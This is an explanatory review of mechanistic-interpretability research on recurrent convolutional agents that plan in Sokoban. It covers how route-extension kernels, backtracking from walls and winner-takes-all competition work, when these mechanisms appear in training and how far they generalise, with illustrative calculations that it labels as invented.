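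These first marks can be a few squares long, because a 9x9 kernel covers more than a square's immediate neighbours. They are also only guesses, since a target on open floor should get marks on all four sides, each in a different channel, although only one box will arrive there, from one side. The encoding of the board enters every layer at every tick, so the network keeps renewing the marks while the rest of the computation determines which belong to a usable route.

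### Copying a route onto the next square

The kernels that lengthen a route update a layer's hidden state using either the hidden state of the layer below or the layer's own hidden state from the previous tick. Taufeeque's team call the kernels that extend a route in a straight line *linear plan extension kernels*. The forward kind copies activation one square along the channel's direction, so a mark for a push to the right on one square produces the same mark on the square to its right. The backward kind copies activation one square in the opposite direction.

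Both extensions follow from the rules of the game. A route can be extended from a box because a box pushed right lands on the next square to the right, and another push can move it further. A route can be extended back from a target because a box must reach a square before it can be pushed right from it, and it may have got there by being pushed from the square to the left.

The copying goes through the gates, so it is not exact. Take a channel that marks moves with positive numbers, and suppose the neighbouring square holds 0.6. Let the kernel weights be 1.5 for the gates $i$ and $o$ and 2 for $j$. (These weights are invented, though they are within the range of -2 to 2 that the team uses to plot its kernels.) If we ignore the old cell state and all other inputs,

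$$i = o = \tanh(0.9) = 0.72, \quad j = \sigma(1.2) = 0.77, \quad h = 0.72 \times \tanh(0.72 \times 0.77) = 0.36$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The new square gets a mark of the right sign but only 60% of the strength. In the network, several channels contribute to each mark and the ticks repeat, which can build it up again.

Most boxes have to change direction somewhere, so the network must also extend routes around turns. *Turn plan extension kernels* pass activation from a channel for one direction to a channel for another. If a box goes right from a square, it could next go down from the square to the right, or it could have arrived by a push down from the square above. A kernel from a box-right to a box-down channel can therefore continue the route by adding activation at the square to the right, or trace it back by adding activation at the square above. The team reports that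 a single turn kernel does both.

The turn kernels have smaller weights than the linear ones, which makes going straight the default. The gates amplify this difference, so halving all the weights in the example above reduces the new mark from 0.36 to 0.11, less than a third of its original strength. At a junction, the straight continuation therefore starts out much stronger than a turn, and the competition between directions, described in the next section, can then settle the choice in its favor. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe the same order in their *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* slides, where the kernels first extend the plan in straight lines, then add turns near walls or near squares marked for a perpendicular direction.

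This is a sensible default for Sokoban. After pushing a box right, the agent is on the box's left and can immediately push it right again. To push the box down, the agent must first walk to the square above it, which takes at least two moves.

### Stopping at targets, boxes and walls

The extension kernels have no built-in stopping condition. Applied to a finished route, the forward kernel would put a mark on the target, as if the box should be pushed off it again, and the backward kernel would put one behind the box. The network prevents this with negative contributions where a route should end. These come directly from the encoder or from entity channels, which mark things such as targets.

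The team showed this for a box-right channel in the middle layer. They split the input to its $o$ gate by source and drew each source's contribution as a map of the board. The contribution from a box-right channel in the bottom layer extended past both ends of the route. The encoder and the bottom layer's target channels contributed negative values there, which cancelled the excess.

The paper is inconsistent about the box end of the route. The caption to these maps places the spillover on the squares of the box and the target, but a box-right channel should be active on the box's own square, because the first push starts there. Elsewhere the team says that routes stop at squares adjacent to boxes, and that the negative contribution falls on the square to the left of the box. This second description fits the channel's meaning better.

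In the example with invented numbers, suppose the square to the right of the mark is a target, and the target subtracts 1.5 from the input to $o$. The other gates stay the same, but $o$ is now $\tanh(0.9 - 1.5) = -0.54$, and the hidden state is about -0.27. The route stops, leaving a negative number in the last square instead of zero. At walls, such negative numbers can also spread back and erase a route that leads nowhere, as the next section explains.

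The same signals remove the marks for pushes that the agent has already made. When a box moves, the new image reaches the network at the first tick of the next game step. The encoder kernels for many path channels respond to the agent or a box with the opposite sign from the one that marks a planned move, so when the agent arrives on a square, this response deletes the mark there. Without it, the backward kernels would keep restoring the mark from the rest of the route.

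### A toy corridor

An invented example shows how these parts work together. Seven squares, numbered 0 to 6, lie in a row with walls above and below. The agent is on square 0, the box is on square 1, and the target is square 6. The correct plan is to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 5.

Suppose the encoder marks only one square at each end of the route, square 1 for the box and square 5 for the target. Each extension then marks the neighbours of every marked square, except where a stopping signal prevents it.

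| Extensions so far | Marked squares, growing from both ends | Marked squares, growing forward only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | complete | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | complete | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Growing the route from both ends takes two extensions, compared with four from the box alone. For a route with twelve marked squares, it takes five compared with eleven. Without the stopping signals, the first extension would spread marks from square 5 to the target and from square 1 to square 0.

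In a bent corridor, squares 1 and 2 are still in a row, but squares 3 to 6 run down from square 2, with the target at the bottom. Square 2 has a wall to its right and a floor square above it, where the agent can stand to push the box down. The plan is now to push the box right from square 1 and down from each of squares 2 to 5.

The encoder marks square 1 in the box-right channel and square 5 in the box-down channel. At the first extension, the wall stops the forward linear kernel from continuing the box-right route onto square 2. The turn kernel marks square 2 in the box-down channel instead, and the backward linear kernel marks square 4. At the second extension, both neighbours of square 3 contribute to its mark, which completes the route.

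Without the turn kernel, the backward route would still have reached square 2, but only at the third extension. Two straight pieces that meet can form a route with one corner. But if the route has two corners, such as right, then down, then right again, neither the box nor the target is in line with the middle stretch, so only a turn kernel can start that stretch.

### How fast a route grows

Each extension in the toy example takes one layer, so a route could grow at each end by up to three squares per tick, or nine per game step.

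To reach this speed, the network needs a channel for the same direction in every layer, so that each layer can pass the route to the next and the top layer can pass it back to the bottom one. The team lists box-left and box-right channels in all three layers, but box-up channels only in the bottom and top layers, and box-down channels only in the bottom and middle layers. With these channels alone, a straight route up or down would gain just one square per tick, because the missing channel breaks the loop. The network may fill the gaps with channels that combine directions. For example, one in the top layer marks pushes down and to the left, although the team notes that it is noisy at first and settles later than the other channels for pushes down.

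As evidence of fast growth, the team describes a 20x20 level on which the marks extend 7 to 10 squares from the box and from the target "within the first four steps". If these are game steps, the route grows by about two squares per step at each end, or less than one per tick. However, the caption labels this map as tick 0 of step 1. The team numbers ticks from 0, and if they also number steps from 0, this is the fourth tick of the episode. The route would then have grown by about two squares per tick at each end, close to the limit of three.

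The second reading seems more likely, because step 1 cannot be the fourth game step under either way of counting. The encoder also supplies the first few squares at once, so the extension kernels have to cover less than the full 7 to 10 squares. Both readings fit the architecture, and in either case a route grows by more than one square per game step. On much larger boards, the marks fade as a route lengthens, and a later section describes how scaling up the kernels partly corrects this.

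### Averages and individual kernels

Each layer has a separate 3x3 kernel for every combination of input channel, output channel and gate. Counting only the connections from hidden states, there are 24,576 kernels. To find common patterns, the team averaged the kernels over channels with the same role. The averages for the agent-movement channels, for example, show clear forward and backward extension.

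The individual kernels are much less tidy. The team plotted the kernels between box channels for the same direction, after correcting for the channels' offsets, and states that many have the ideal pattern but most do not. The captions for both sets of plots describe box-down kernels, but the second set includes connections from the middle layer to the top layer, where the team lists no box-down channel. The second caption is probably a copy of the first, since the layout of its plots would fit the box-right channels, of which there are two in each layer.

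An average can still describe the computation correctly when the individual kernels do not resemble it. Suppose two channels carry the same route and feed the same gate. Their kernels, written as weights for the square to the left, the square itself and the square to the right, are $(1.4, -0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.6, 0.8, -0.2)$. Neither kernel copies only from the left, but the gate adds their contributions, so together they act as the kernel $(2, 0, 0)$, which does copy only from the left.

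This averaging works only if the channels carry nearly the same activations. Short-term and long-term channels often differ, some channels mark moves with negative numbers, and the regressions in the previous section showed that some channels fit their labels much better than others. Averaging over different gates or output channels is even less justified, because the network never adds those contributions directly. The averaged kernels are therefore a good summary of what the weights tend to do, but they cannot be used to calculate exactly how a particular route will grow.

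The map of contributions to the box-right channel is useful because it uses the network's actual weights and activations. It shows the spillover and the cancellation in one channel on one level. Together with the averages, it is good evidence that the kernels extend routes, although it doesn't measure how much of the growth they account for.

### How much of a transition model is this?

A transition model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A complete one for Sokoban would take a move and the positions of the walls, boxes and agent, and give the new positions. Taufeeque and colleagues claim only that the kernels encode the change in position that each action causes, and they call this part of a learned transition model.

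The claim is reasonable if "part" is taken literally. The linear and turn kernels encode that a push moves a box one square in the direction of the push, and which pushes can come before or after it. They do not encode whether a push is possible. In the bent corridor, the backward kernel would extend the box-down route from square 2 to the floor square above it, but no box could be pushed down from there because the agent would have to stand inside the wall. The kernel has the same weights on every square, so information about walls has to come from elsewhere. The kernels also do not encode how moving one box opens or blocks a path for another.

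The team also counts the deletion of completed pushes as evidence for an internal transition model. This is less convincing, because the network deletes a push after receiving an image of the new board, so it can keep the plan up to date without predicting anything.

Researchers had earlier built a similar division of labour into a network by hand. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, designed the VIN, one of the planning architectures that the DRC outperformed on Sokoban. It imitates value iteration, a standard planning algorithm that repeatedly updates an estimate $V$ of how good each state is:

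$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_n(s') \Big]$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $P$ the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. In a VIN, each action has its own channel, and the kernel weights stand for the discounted transition probabilities. In grid experiments, Tamar's team used 3x3 kernels and made the number of updates proportional to the grid's size, so that information from the goal could reach every square.

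Such kernels have the same limitation as those in the DRC. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) points out that the transition probabilities in a VIN are the same everywhere on the grid. As a result, every action is allowed in every state, which *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) describes as problematic. Tamar and colleagues' design instead accounts for obstacles through the reward. A separate part of the network can assign negative rewards near obstacles and a high reward to the goal.

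In the DRC, too, general-purpose kernels handle movement, while negative contributions at particular squares handle obstacles. But no one designed the DRC this way, and two differences from a VIN affect how it plans. A VIN spreads values only backward from the goal, so the target would take five updates to affect square 1 of the straight toy corridor. A VIN also keeps only the best action's value on each square before the next update, whereas the DRC has separate channels for the four directions. The DRC can therefore hold several incompatible pushes on one square, and needs some way to choose between them.

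## How does the agent drop a failing route or choose between two?

The extension kernels lengthen any route that looks promising locally, so the network often holds routes that cannot work, or several routes for one box. Bush and colleagues saw such routes appear and then be replaced by others in the plans they decoded from their agent. Taufeeque and colleagues later found how the FAR.AI agent removes a route and how it chooses between two.

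### Short routes that could not work

Bush's team counts an agent as planning only if it evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences. A network that formed one route per box and always followed it would not qualify, which is why revisions matter to the team. They published five examples from handcrafted levels in which the agent replaces a short, unworkable box route with a longer one.

In one of these, the plan at the first tick is to push the upper-left box down into a corridor and then right along it to a target. Every square on this route is free, but the box would plug the corridor. The agent could then never get to the left of the box to push it right, and would lose access to another box and target. Over the following ticks, the arrows move to a longer route that avoids the corridor. In another level, the plan after the first tick follows the shortest route, which includes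 a push to the left that the agent cannot make. This route starts to change at the next tick.

The remaining examples are similar. In all five, the box's path seems open, but the agent could not make one of the pushes. By contrast, the mechanism in the FAR.AI agent, discussed later, responds to walls that block the route itself.

### Two boxes for one target

In five other levels, the early plan sends two boxes to the same target. In one of them, the lower-left and upper-left boxes both have routes to the leftmost target for the first three ticks, but the upper-left box cannot reach any other target. During the fourth and fifth ticks, the lower-left box's arrows change to lead to a target at the top right, which leaves the leftmost target free.

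Bush and colleagues infer that the network has learned that a box on a target fills it. But the route to the top right is probably longer, so it may have taken until the fourth tick to form and then replaced the first route for reasons unrelated to the upper-left box. Removing that box from the level would test this. If the lower-left box still switched targets, the conflict between the boxes could not be the cause.

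These are again selected cases, so they do not show how often a bad early route survives.

### Walls that appear and disappear

Walls never move in Boxoban, so the agent never trained on levels that change. In five handcrafted levels, Bush's team added a wall after the first step to block a box's planned route. The decoded plan changed to a route around the new wall in all five, even when the detour was much longer. In one level, the original plan was to push a box down to a target, and the new plan was to push it right, down, left and then up.

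The team then removed a wall to open a shorter route. This time the plan changed in only three of the five levels.

| Wall removed after | Planned route before | Shorter route now open | Did the plan change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Up, right, down | Straight right | Yes |
| Step 1 | Around a wall | Straight down | Yes |
| Step 2 | Left, up, right | Right, up | Yes |
| Step 2 | Up and around a wall | Through the gap | No |
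| Step 3 | Right, up, left, down | Left, up | No |

Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching for alternatives. The table fits this, since the plan was more likely to change when the wall disappeared early, before the old route had much time to form. But the two earliest removals opened a straight line to the target, which may be the easiest kind of route to build. Five levels are too few to separate the two explanations. The published maps also stop after six steps, so in the last level the network had only three more steps to change its plan.

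The agent could still solve a level by its old route after a wall disappeared, but not after one was added. A network might well learn to abandon failing routes without learning to look for a better route when its current one works.

### Backtracking from a wall

Taufeeque and colleagues show how the FAR.AI agent abandons a failed route on a 20x20 level with a box and a distant target. The network's output layer fits only 10x10 boards, so they replace it with a small probe that predicts the next move. They label three of the level's squares D1, D2 and D3.

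1. Routes start to grow forward from the box and backward from the target.
2. The backward route reaches D1, where it can continue up or turn left. It is growing against the direction of travel, so continuing up means that the box would later move down, and turning left means that the box would later move right. The linear kernels are stronger than the turn kernels, so the route continues up.
3. At D2, the route meets a wall and turns, now in the channels for pushes to the right. It runs on until it meets another wall at D3.
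4. The wall at D3 produces a strong negative activation, which spreads back along the route towards D2 and weakens the box-down activation at D1.
5. The alternative at D1, a push to the right, becomes active. The backward route grows in this new direction until it joins the forward route from the box.

The team writes that the route "turns right" at D2, but this must refer to the box-right channel, where a backward route grows to the left on the board.

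The level also gives an idea of how long a revision takes. The map that shows the route at D3 is from tick 1 of step 5. The paper labels the map of the successful route T28, and the slides by Taufeeque and colleagues date the same map to tick 1 of step 9. The two labels agree if the team numbers both steps and ticks from zero, since 9 × 3 + 1 = 28. Abandoning the dead end and completing the other route therefore took at most 12 ticks, or four game steps, after the first of these maps. (This numbering also supports the faster estimate of route growth in the previous section.)

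The network can erase a route with the same kernels it uses to extend routes, by carrying negative activation back along the route. The backward kernel extended the route from D2 to D3, and the forward kernel carried the negative activation from D3 back to D2. If the forward kernel extends a route from a box and the route hits a wall, the backward kernel carries the negative activation back toward the box.

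The gates make this less simple than it sounds. Take the invented weights from the previous section, 1.5 for the gates $i$ and $o$ and 2 for $j$. A square next to a mark of 0.6 received a mark of 0.36. Suppose its neighbour on the other side now holds -0.5 because of a wall, and the kernels copy from that side with the same weights. Then

$$i = o = \tanh(0.9 - 0.75) = 0.15, \quad j = \sigma(1.2 - 1.0) = 0.55, \quad h = 0.15 \times \tanh(0.15 \times 0.55) = 0.01$$

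and the mark is practically gone. But if the neighbour held -1, both $i$ and $o$ would be negative, and their product would leave a small positive mark of about 0.09. For the square to become negative and pass the signal on, only one of the two gates can change sign. In the channel that the team examined, $o$ is strongly negative on wall squares such as D3, which is how the negative number arises there.

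The stretch from D3 to D2 is in a box-right channel, and the stretch from D2 to D1 is in the box-down channels. The team does not explain how the negative activation crosses between these channels. The turn kernels connect channels for different directions, so they could carry it across at D2, just as they carried the route itself.

### Making the wall positive

If the negative activation at D3 causes the backtracking, removing it should leave the bad route in place. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations on the wall squares near D3 with their absolute values, turning -0.8 into +0.8, for example. The edited network did not backtrack, and its route ran through the wall at the point when the unedited network had found the correct route.

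This shows that the sign of the activation at the wall matters. But a positive number in a path channel marks a planned push, which the extension kernels then continue, so the route through the wall could be partly a response to this false mark. Setting the wall squares to zero would have tested more cleanly whether the negative number is needed.

The team then made the same edit on many ordinary transitions from 512 levels. They selected transitions where the activation on a planned square fell by more than half in one step, after a neighbouring square's activation had been negative in a path channel. An edit succeeded if making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the fall.

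| Channels | Success, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| Long-term | 85.1% ± 5.0 |
| Short-term | 48.9% ± 3.3 |

Without the edit, the success rate would be zero, because the team selected only squares whose activation fell. The result for long-term channels is therefore strong evidence that negative activation on one square helps to erase the plan on the next. It is weaker evidence about complete revisions like the one at D1, because the test covers only one neighbouring square and one step. The team also does not report how often a plan square loses its activation without a negative neighbour.

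Taufeeque's team expected a lower figure for the short-term channels. Long-term channels hold moves that are still far off, which the network would revise by backtracking. In short-term channels, the network also uses negative activations to choose between directions and in heuristics that prevent deadlocks, so changing one neighbour often leaves another cause in place. The team thinks filtering out these cases would raise the figure.

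That is plausible, and there may be another cause, which the team does not mention. Whenever the agent makes a planned move, the network deletes that move from its plan, which also produces a sharp fall on one square. These deletions should be common in short-term channels, and making a neighbouring square positive would not necessarily prevent them.

The short-term figure matters, though, because it may cover most of the selected transitions. If the intervals are ordinary binomial ones, their widths imply about 195 transitions for long-term channels and 880 for short-term ones, so the edit would have succeeded in only about 55% of them overall.

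### Choosing between two open routes

Backtracking removes a route that fails, but the agent cannot use it to choose between two routes that both work. Taufeeque and colleagues studied this choice in the level described earlier, where the box can reach the target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. The two routes share only the starting square and the target.

At the second tick, the box-down and box-right channels have nearly equal activations on the box's square. The kernels between short-term path channels then make each direction strengthen itself and weaken the others on the same square, which the team calls a winner-takes-all mechanism.

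A simplified version shows why a small lead is enough. Let $a$ and $b$ be the activations for down and right on the box's square. Each keeps a multiple $s$ of itself, loses a multiple $r$ of its rival, and receives the same support $e$ from the rest of the network:

$$a' = s\,a - r\,b + e, \qquad b' = s\,b - r\,a + e$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$a' - b' = (s + r)(a - b)$$

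so the difference grows with every update if $s + r$ is greater than 1. With $s = r = 1$ and $e = 0.5$, activations of 0.51 and 0.49 become 0.52 and 0.48, then 0.54 and 0.46, and after five updates they are 0.82 and 0.18. (These numbers are invented, and the real update passes through the gates.)

If the two activations were exactly equal, their difference would stay at zero and the agent would never choose a direction for the box. The trained weights prevent this because the box-down channels strengthen themselves slightly more than the box-right channels do. In the simplified version, raising $s$ to 1.02 for down alone turns a tie at 0.50 into 0.51 for down and 0.50 for right, and the gap then grows. Nothing in Sokoban favours down over right, so this bias is probably an accident of training. It does no harm when the routes are equally good.

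The network chooses the direction down for the box's square at the sixth tick. According to the team, the kernels keep extending the routes until the eighth tick, so the network apparently chooses without comparing two finished routes.

Directions compete only within the same square, so this competition can directly explain only what happens on the box's square. The other squares of the losing route have no competing direction. Their activations probably fade because the route has lost its start, or because negative activation spreads along it from the box's square, as it does from a wall. If so, the network needs both the competition and one of these effects to clear a complete route.

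To test the role of the connections, the team set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active. Kernels between these channels also extend routes around turns, so the edit may have removed some of that ability too. But that loss should make a route with a corner harder to keep, so the missing inhibition better explains why both routes survived. The team showed this on only one specially built level.

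This account is also in tension with the one for the 20x20 level. Taufeeque's team writes that long-term channels do not take part in the competition. Yet the team attributes the choice to continue up at D1 to winner-takes-all, and the box-right channel it examined on that level is long-term. Perhaps short-term channels made the choice at D1 and the long-term channel followed. Or perhaps the stronger linear kernels gave the straight continuation such a large lead that no competition was needed.

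### Making room for a later push

When the agent plans to push two boxes off the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second push until the first is over. The new observation clears the first push from the short-term channels, as described in the previous section, and the second push then has to move into those channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues examined a short-term box-down channel in the middle layer, averaging the inputs to its gates over squares where one box went right at time 0 and another went down later. A long-term box-down channel supports this channel's $o$ gate throughout. Before time 0, however, a short-term box-right channel sends a large negative input to the $j$ gate, which brings $j$ close to zero and keeps the short-term box-down channel inactive. Once the first box has gone right, the box-right signal disappears, $j$ rises, and the downward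 push appears in the short-term box-down channel.

The update formula shows how one gate can hold back the whole signal. If we ignore the old cell state and set $i = o = 0.8$, then

$$h = 0.8 \times \tanh(0.8 \times 0.05) = 0.03 \quad \text{when } j = 0.05$$

$$h = 0.8 \times \tanh(0.8 \times 0.7) = 0.41 \quad \text{when } j = 0.7$$

(The real channel marks downward pushes with negative numbers, which changes the signs but not the principle.)

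It probably matters that the inhibition acts through $j$, because this gate cannot go below zero and so can silence the channel without reversing its sign. A strong negative input to $o$ could reverse the sign, as it does at a wall. The extension kernels might then spread the reversed signal along the second box's route, erasing a route the network still needs. The team does not make this argument, but it would explain why waiting for another box has a different effect from hitting a wall.

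"Transfer" is a slightly misleading name, because the long-term channel does not always lose its copy. According to the team's notes, marks in one long-term box-down channel fade as other channels start to represent the same pushes, while marks in the long-term box-up channel remain. The evidence for transfer is weaker than for backtracking, because it comes from averaged inputs and no experiment blocked the inhibition to see whether the second push would appear too early.

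### What the mechanisms leave unexplained

These mechanisms come from the FAR.AI agent, while the decoded revisions come from Bush's agent, whose weights nobody has analyzed in the same way. If the two networks work alike, the revisions that follow a wall change are the easiest to explain. A new wall would put a negative activation on the planned route, which would spread and let another route take over. Removing a wall creates no negative activation on the old route, so a new route would have to grow through the gap and then compete with the established one, which suppresses other directions on the box's square. The agent could therefore keep the old route despite a shortcut, even without a special marker for completed routes, and a shortcut that opens late should be at a greater disadvantage than one that opens early.

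The short routes that could not work are harder to explain, because no wall lay across them. In some of these levels, the agent would have had to stand on a square it could not reach. If that square is itself a wall, the encoder could detect this locally and put a negative activation on the planned push, although Taufeeque's team does not demonstrate such a case. The case where the box would plug the corridor is harder to explain. The square to the left of the box is presumably free there, but the box would cut the agent off from it, and a local wall detector cannot compute that.

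Neither backtracking nor winner-takes-all explains why a box should give up a target that another box needs. Two routes to the same target may share no squares before it, or they may merge and follow the same directions from there. In either case, their directions don't compete. Winner-takes-all could switch the box to another route once that route is strong, but something else must make the network favor that route because of the other box. The team's notes describe one channel that marks unsolved boxes and targets and another that sometimes marks the next target. These might contribute, but nobody has traced a reassignment through them.

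Taufeeque and colleagues list two further behaviours that they cannot explain. In one, the agent sometimes carries out part of its plan for one box, works on a second box, and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The path channels hold the routes for both boxes, but the team does not know what makes the agent switch between them.

Slightly altering the shape of an obstacle or moving the agent by one square can also change which route the agent chooses, even when the alteration doesn't affect which route is best. Some sensitivity is expected because winner-takes-all turns a tiny difference between two routes into a firm choice, but this doesn't explain where the difference comes from.

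## When does this planning appear in training, and how far does it generalise?

The results so far come from two fully trained networks, tested mostly on boards like those they trained on. Both teams also examined checkpoints, copies of a network saved during training, to find out when planning first appears. They then looked for the same kinds of plans in other networks and on unfamiliar boards.

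### The first 50 million steps of Bush et al.'s agent

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million of their agent's 250 million training steps. A partly trained agent plays differently from a finished one, which changes the probe labels, so the team trained new 1x1 probes for each checkpoint on that checkpoint's own episodes. They also tested each checkpoint on 1,000 medium levels and counted the levels it failed without thinking steps but solved with five.

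The probes' F1 scores rose mostly early in training, and by 50 million steps they were only somewhat below those for the finished agent. Checkpoints with higher scores also tended to solve more additional levels when given thinking steps, whichever layer the probe used. Bush's team takes this correlation as a sign that the agent uses the decoded plans for planning.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 50 checkpoints come from a single training run in which nearly everything improves. The agent's success rate on ordinary levels would probably correlate with F1 too. F1 can also rise because the agent becomes easier to predict, since no probe can tell where a box will go if the agent pushes it around aimlessly. The count of extra levels solved with thinking steps also doesn't subtract the levels that the agent solves only without them. If thinking steps made the agent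 solve 50 levels it would otherwise fail and fail 50 it would otherwise solve, the count would be 50, even though the agent solved no more levels overall.

The agent did not start benefiting from thinking steps long before a probe could decode its plans. If it had, the plans could not have explained the benefit, and the comparison would have counted against the team's account.

The team also measured, at each checkpoint, how much F1 rose between the first and fifteenth tick of five thinking steps. Checkpoints whose plans improved more during these steps also solved more extra levels. This ties the benefit to what happens during the steps, and not just to the agent's general skill. But like the first comparison, this one relies on a single training run. Comparing separately trained networks at the same stage of training would avoid that weakness.

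### When the FAR.AI agent's mechanisms appear

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for planning in the weights of the FAR.AI agent's checkpoints. Their 2025 paper tracks the winner-takes-all mechanism, in which channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square. For each checkpoint, they averaged the weights that connect short-term box channels for the same direction (*self*) and for different directions (*cross*), then combined the two averages into an index:

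$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{self} - \text{cross}}{|\text{self}| + |\text{cross}|}$$

In the finished network, self is about 0.5 and cross about -0.2, so the index is 0.7/0.7 = 1. For the first 10 million steps, both averages were close to zero and the index was about -1. Over the next 9 million steps, self became positive and cross became negative. The index reached +1 at 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training, and the weights kept growing after that.

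The team calls this a rapid phase transition, but the index would jump even if the weights changed slowly. It equals +1 whenever self is positive and cross is negative, however small they are. Averages of 0.001 and -0.001 give the same index as 0.5 and -0.2. The switch at 19 million steps therefore shows when the weights first had the right signs. The competition may have become strong enough to decide between routes much later. The team also writes that the plan extension kernels and the winner-takes-all kernels emerged in distinct phases, but it reports the timing only for the winner-takes-all kernels.

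The agent's behaviour also suggests that planning appears early in training. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues measured the benefit of thinking time as the success rate with eight thinking steps minus the rate with none. Most of the benefit appeared in the first 70 million training steps. After that, it kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones.

The team suggests that the network learned better heuristics for the medium levels. That may be true, but the benefit of extra time would probably have shrunk anyway, because the agent failed fewer and fewer of these levels without it.

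| Training steps | Unfiltered test levels solved | Medium levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% |

The finished agent fails 23.4% of medium levels. Six thinking steps let it solve an extra 4.7% of levels, which is about a fifth of those failures if the figure refers to medium levels, as it appears to. If the thinking steps had also fixed a fifth of the agent's failures 100 million steps into training, they would have let it solve about an extra 10% of levels. The benefit could therefore halve during training even if the network used extra time equally well throughout. The agent may also have learned to make its own thinking time by walking in circles, which would leave less for the forced steps to add.

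### Four more training runs

The weight-level account comes from one network, and another training run might have produced a different solution. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore examined four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random seeds.

They labelled the channels with a program instead of by hand. For each channel, the program computes the AUC for predicting box or agent moves in each direction, trying various offsets and both signs. It labels the channel if the AUC exceeds 95%. A channel counts as long-term if it predicts moves 50 steps ahead better than the next move, and as short-term if it predicts the next move better.

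| Network | Box | Agent | Long-term | Short-term | Grid next action | Pooled next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main network | 31 | 7 | 5 | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| New network 1 | 21 | 7 | 2 | 26 | 3 | 3 |
| New network 2 | 28 | 8 | 5 | 31 | 4 | 4 |
| New network 3 | 27 | 8 | 5 | 30 | 4 | 3 |
| New network 4 | 27 | 6 | 5 | 28 | 3 | 3 |

The counts are similar across networks, but the program's labels are rough. On the main network, the program finds the box and agent channels with an F1 of 73.7% against the hand labels. For example, two lists of 38 channels would get this score if they had 28 channels in common.

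The main network's row also conflicts with the hand labels, which give 20 box channels and 10 agent channels. The team marks the row "Manual", but it seems to hold the program's output, because it has three grid-next-action channels and the program found three of the four. Some of the extra box channels are probably combined channels, for which the program has no label. The search over offsets could also lead the program to label agent channels as box channels, since the agent is always one square behind the box when it pushes.

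By this count, one of the new networks has only two long-term channels, too few to have one for each direction as the main network does. Either the program missed some channels, or this network stores distant pushes differently.

The four new networks seem to have the same structure as the main network, at least on average. The averaged kernels in all four extend routes forward and backward. The evidence for winner-takes-all is slightly less clear, because the team writes in one place that "most" networks have the pattern and in another that all do. The editing experiments that show what this structure does, including those on backtracking, come from the main network.

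### Other architectures and another game

Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9), which apply as many layers before each move as DRC(3,3). DRC(9,1) runs its layers only once per game step, so repeated ticks are not essential for planning, although the agent can still carry a plan between steps in its memory.

The team also reports evidence of planning in a ResNet. This is a bigger change, because a ResNet has no memory and has to work out any plan afresh before each move. It also cannot benefit from thinking steps, so there is no link between plans and extra time to support the case for planning, as there is for the DRC. The ResNet that Taufeeque's team trained for comparison solved 97.9% of unfiltered levels, close to DRC(3,3), but only 59.4% of medium ones, where it fell further behind.

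The evidence from a second game, Mini PacMan, is preliminary. It comes from probes on a DRC agent, so it does not show that the agent uses the decoded information.

All these networks are convolutional and process the board as a grid, which makes a square-by-square plan a natural solution. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that a transformer, an ordinary LSTM or even a convolutional ResNet might learn a different algorithm, as might a network trained on another game. Bush's team considers it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. All the networks come from these two overlapping teams.

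### Boards with no agent or extra boxes

Bush and colleagues also showed their network five levels with no agent on the board. Its chosen moves had no effect, and it had never trained on such levels. The decoded box routes still connected boxes to targets. The network can therefore plan a box's route without first working out where the agent is or what it can reach. This fits the weights of the FAR.AI agent, where routes can start from boxes and targets alone. With no agent to push the boxes, the team couldn't compare the decoded routes with later pushes and could judge them only by looking at them.

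In some of these levels, the network formed a plan and then lost it after many steps, leaving no arrows. The team has no explanation, but the network's memory may drift when the board stays the same for much longer than it usually did in training. Similar drift could explain why too much thinking time makes the FAR.AI agent fail one level that it otherwise solves.

Five other examples have more boxes than the training levels, three with five boxes and two with six. The decoded routes again connect boxes to targets. This helps explain why DRC agents can solve levels with extra boxes, but the result is not very surprising, since the network applies the same kernels at every square. A harder test would be whether the network still assigns each box to a suitable target when more wrong pairings are possible.

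### Replacing the output layer

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the FAR.AI agent's output layer, which fits only 10x10 boards, to test the agent on larger levels. They took four probes that predict the next move from each square of the top layer, one per direction, and combined their outputs over the whole board. The score for direction $a$ is

$$z_a = 1.21\,\text{mean}_a - 0.06\,\text{max}_a + 0.21\,\text{pos}_a + b_a$$

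where the first two terms use the mean and maximum of the probe's outputs, $\text{pos}_a$ is the share of squares where the output is positive, and $b_a$ is a constant for each direction. The agent makes the move with the highest score.

This replacement has seven parameters (three weights and four constants). The 2025 paper gives 135, which probably includes the 32 weights in each of the four probes (4 × 32 + 7 = 135). The earlier paper reports that the replacement picks the same move as the original layer 83% of the time, measured on the levels used to fit the parameters. The later paper reports 77.9%.

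Even with 83% agreement, an agent would complete a 30-move solution less than 1% of the time if every disagreement caused failure. The adjusted network does far better than that, so most disagreements must be harmless. The team tested it on levels from an online collection by Borgar Þorsteinsson, many with more than four boxes.

| Size of level | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side longer than 10 squares | 180 of 482 | 37% |
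| One side longer than 10 | 30 of 203 | 15% |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 59 of 480 | 12% |

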